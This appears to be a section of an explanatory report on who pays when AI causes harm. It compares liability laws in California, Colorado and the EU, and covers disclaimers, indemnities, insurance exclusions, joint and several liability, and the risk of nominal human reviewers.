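| Rule | Main effect on liability or oversight | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | Developers and users of AI cannot argue that it acted autonomously | In force |
| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | Developers and deployers share liability for discrimination according to fault | Due to apply from 1 January 2027 |
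| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers pay for injuries from defective software, even if they were careful | Covers products marketed after 8 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers must appoint capable people to oversee high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers would pay for unintended actions that harm third parties | Discussion draft |

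### Disclaimers, indemnities and insurance

Companies also use contracts to decide who pays. A disclaimer warns customers not to rely on a product. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs or damages. An insurance exclusion lists claims that an insurer will not pay.

Suppose a court orders a bank to pay $100,000 because its loan model discriminated. The table shows how one clause could change who bears the loss. The disclaimer is OpenAI's, and the other clauses are invented examples.

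| Clause | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info" | The bank pays, and finds it harder to recover money from the developer |
| Developer's indemnity | "The developer will pay damages arising from the model's recommendations" | The developer reimburses the bank |
| Customer's indemnity | "The customer will cover claims arising from its use of the model" | The bank pays, even if the applicant sues the developer instead |
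| Insurance exclusion | "This policy does not cover claims arising from the use of AI" | The bank cannot pass the loss to its insurer |

In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) argue that OpenAI's short warning shifts the work of checking answers to users, while the product's confident tone encourages them to trust it. The warning may not excuse the developer in court, but it makes a user who relied on a wrong answer easier to portray as careless.

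Some companies make their customers bear financial losses from AI errors. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan does this with losses caused by its AI agent. The EU's directive would not change this, because it does not cover purely financial losses.

A developer's indemnity gives the bank strong protection from liability, but it does not necessarily make accuracy less important. It gives the developer, which is usually better able to improve the model, a reason to reduce errors. Both effects are weaker if the contract caps the payment. On a $100,000 loss with a $20,000 cap, the bank would still owe $80,000, and the developer would save nothing by preventing any part of the loss above the cap.

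Insurance can also encourage accuracy if the insurer charges more for systems that make more errors. If it charges every bank the same, a bank gains little by choosing a better model. If the policy excludes AI errors, the bank bears those losses itself, which gives it a stronger reason to want accuracy, but a small firm might then be unable to pay its victims. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

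Some of the new laws limit these contracts. In Colorado, developers and deployers generally cannot use an indemnity to escape damages for discrimination that resulted from their own conduct, though they can still buy insurance. In the EU, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person under the directive. In many cases, companies can still agree on how to divide the cost among themselves.

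### Making one company pay for everyone

A legal right to compensation is worth little if the person at fault has no money. American states deal with this problem in different ways. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full amount from any one defendant, which can then try to recover the others' shares.

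Nguyen and colleagues compare proportionate liability with joint and several liability using a loss of $100,000. The victim is 1% at fault, a rich defendant 1% and a poor defendant 98%. The victim's own fault reduces the compensation to $99,000. If the poor defendant has nothing, proportionate liability leaves the victim with $1,000. Joint and several liability lets the victim collect the full $99,000 from the rich defendant.

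One proposal would make companies and users jointly and severally liable when they deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care and together cause an unintended harm that a court cannot divide between them. It responds to a finding that mock jurors often shifted an AI's share of the blame to its user or the victim. Because users usually have less money than companies, this shift can leave victims with less compensation.

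Two of the verdicts on the leaked manuscript show how much is at stake. If the loss were $100,000 and the user had no money, the author would collect:

| Final shares of fault | Proportionate liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Victim 10%, company 55%, user 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| Victim 25%, company 30%, user 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 |

Joint and several liability protects the author if the user cannot pay, but not if a juror puts more blame on the author. In 24% of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, fault moved only to the victim, so the proposal would not have helped.

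The proposal would also change what companies want from AI. A company that may have to pay for its users' mistakes has more reason to prevent them, for example by limiting what an agent can delete, instead of relying on a warning. But the proposal applies only when a company was careless, so companies would still value records that made them look careful.

Nguyen and colleagues found no clear sign that jurors would invent a little fault for a rich company so that the victim could collect from it, as opponents might worry. Explaining the rule raised the chance that a verdict put any fault on the company by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 7.5. As precedents, they cite Nevada and Oregon, which generally use proportionate liability for negligence but make exceptions for some environmental harms, and the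 EU's directive, which allows joint and several liability for defective products.

### The case against stricter rules

Strict liability can discourage useful AI if it applies to machines but not to people. Suppose a hospital's doctors make 50 harmful errors in 1,000 cases, 10 of them negligent, and an AI system would make 20 harmful errors in the same cases. If the hospital pays $10,000 for each error it is liable for, the doctors' negligent errors cost it $100,000. Under strict liability, it would pay for every AI error, for a total of $200,000. The hospital would have a financial reason to keep the doctors, even though they would harm 30 more patients.

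If the developer paid the damages instead, it could raise its price to cover them, with much the same result. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal could slow innovation by smaller companies, but they think better safety would justify that.

The law could avoid the imbalance by treating an AI system more like an employee. Employers generally have to pay for harm that their employees carelessly cause at work. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, a jury found an employee 19% at fault and the employer 45%, and the court added the two shares together. If courts did the same with AI, a company would gain no legal advantage by replacing a person with a machine, or the reverse. Courts would still have to decide what counts as carelessness by a machine.

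European politicians disagree about whether new AI liability rules are needed. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. But Article 26 of the Act, which covers how deployers must oversee AI, does not specify how much to pay someone harmed by it.

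Stricter rules could also lead companies to appoint a nominal reviewer to take the blame. The company would usually still have to pay for its employee's carelessness, but the reviewer's signature could help show that the company had taken care, and managers would have someone to discipline.

Canadian HR Reporter's *‘It was the AI, not me’* (2026) reports on an IBM survey of 8,800 employees, in which 43% said they take the blame when AI goes wrong. Where human resources chiefs shared responsibility for deciding which decisions stayed with people, 76% of employees felt safe questioning or overriding AI, compared with 43% where human resources only advised. Companies that give human resources this responsibility may also treat staff better in other ways, so the survey does not prove that it caused the difference. Vanessa Lapointe, a Canadian employment lawyer, told the publication that discipline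 is appropriate if employees ignore their training or pass on AI output without checking it, but that an honest mistake after proper checks is different.

Colorado's law is meant to prevent review in name only. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, and have the relevant evidence and enough information about the system. The reviewer must also not "default to the system output". But people have a right to this review only if the decision was unfavourable, they ask for a review, and it is commercially reasonable.

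A hospital may find it more useful to blame an independent doctor than an employee, because it could argue that the doctor should pay instead. Mock jurors tend to judge radiologists harshly for overruling an AI that was right. The EU's directive gives patients some protection from such disputes. If a defective diagnostic system injures a patient, the manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the patient by showing that a doctor should have caught the error, though national law may let the manufacturer recover some of the money from the doctor.
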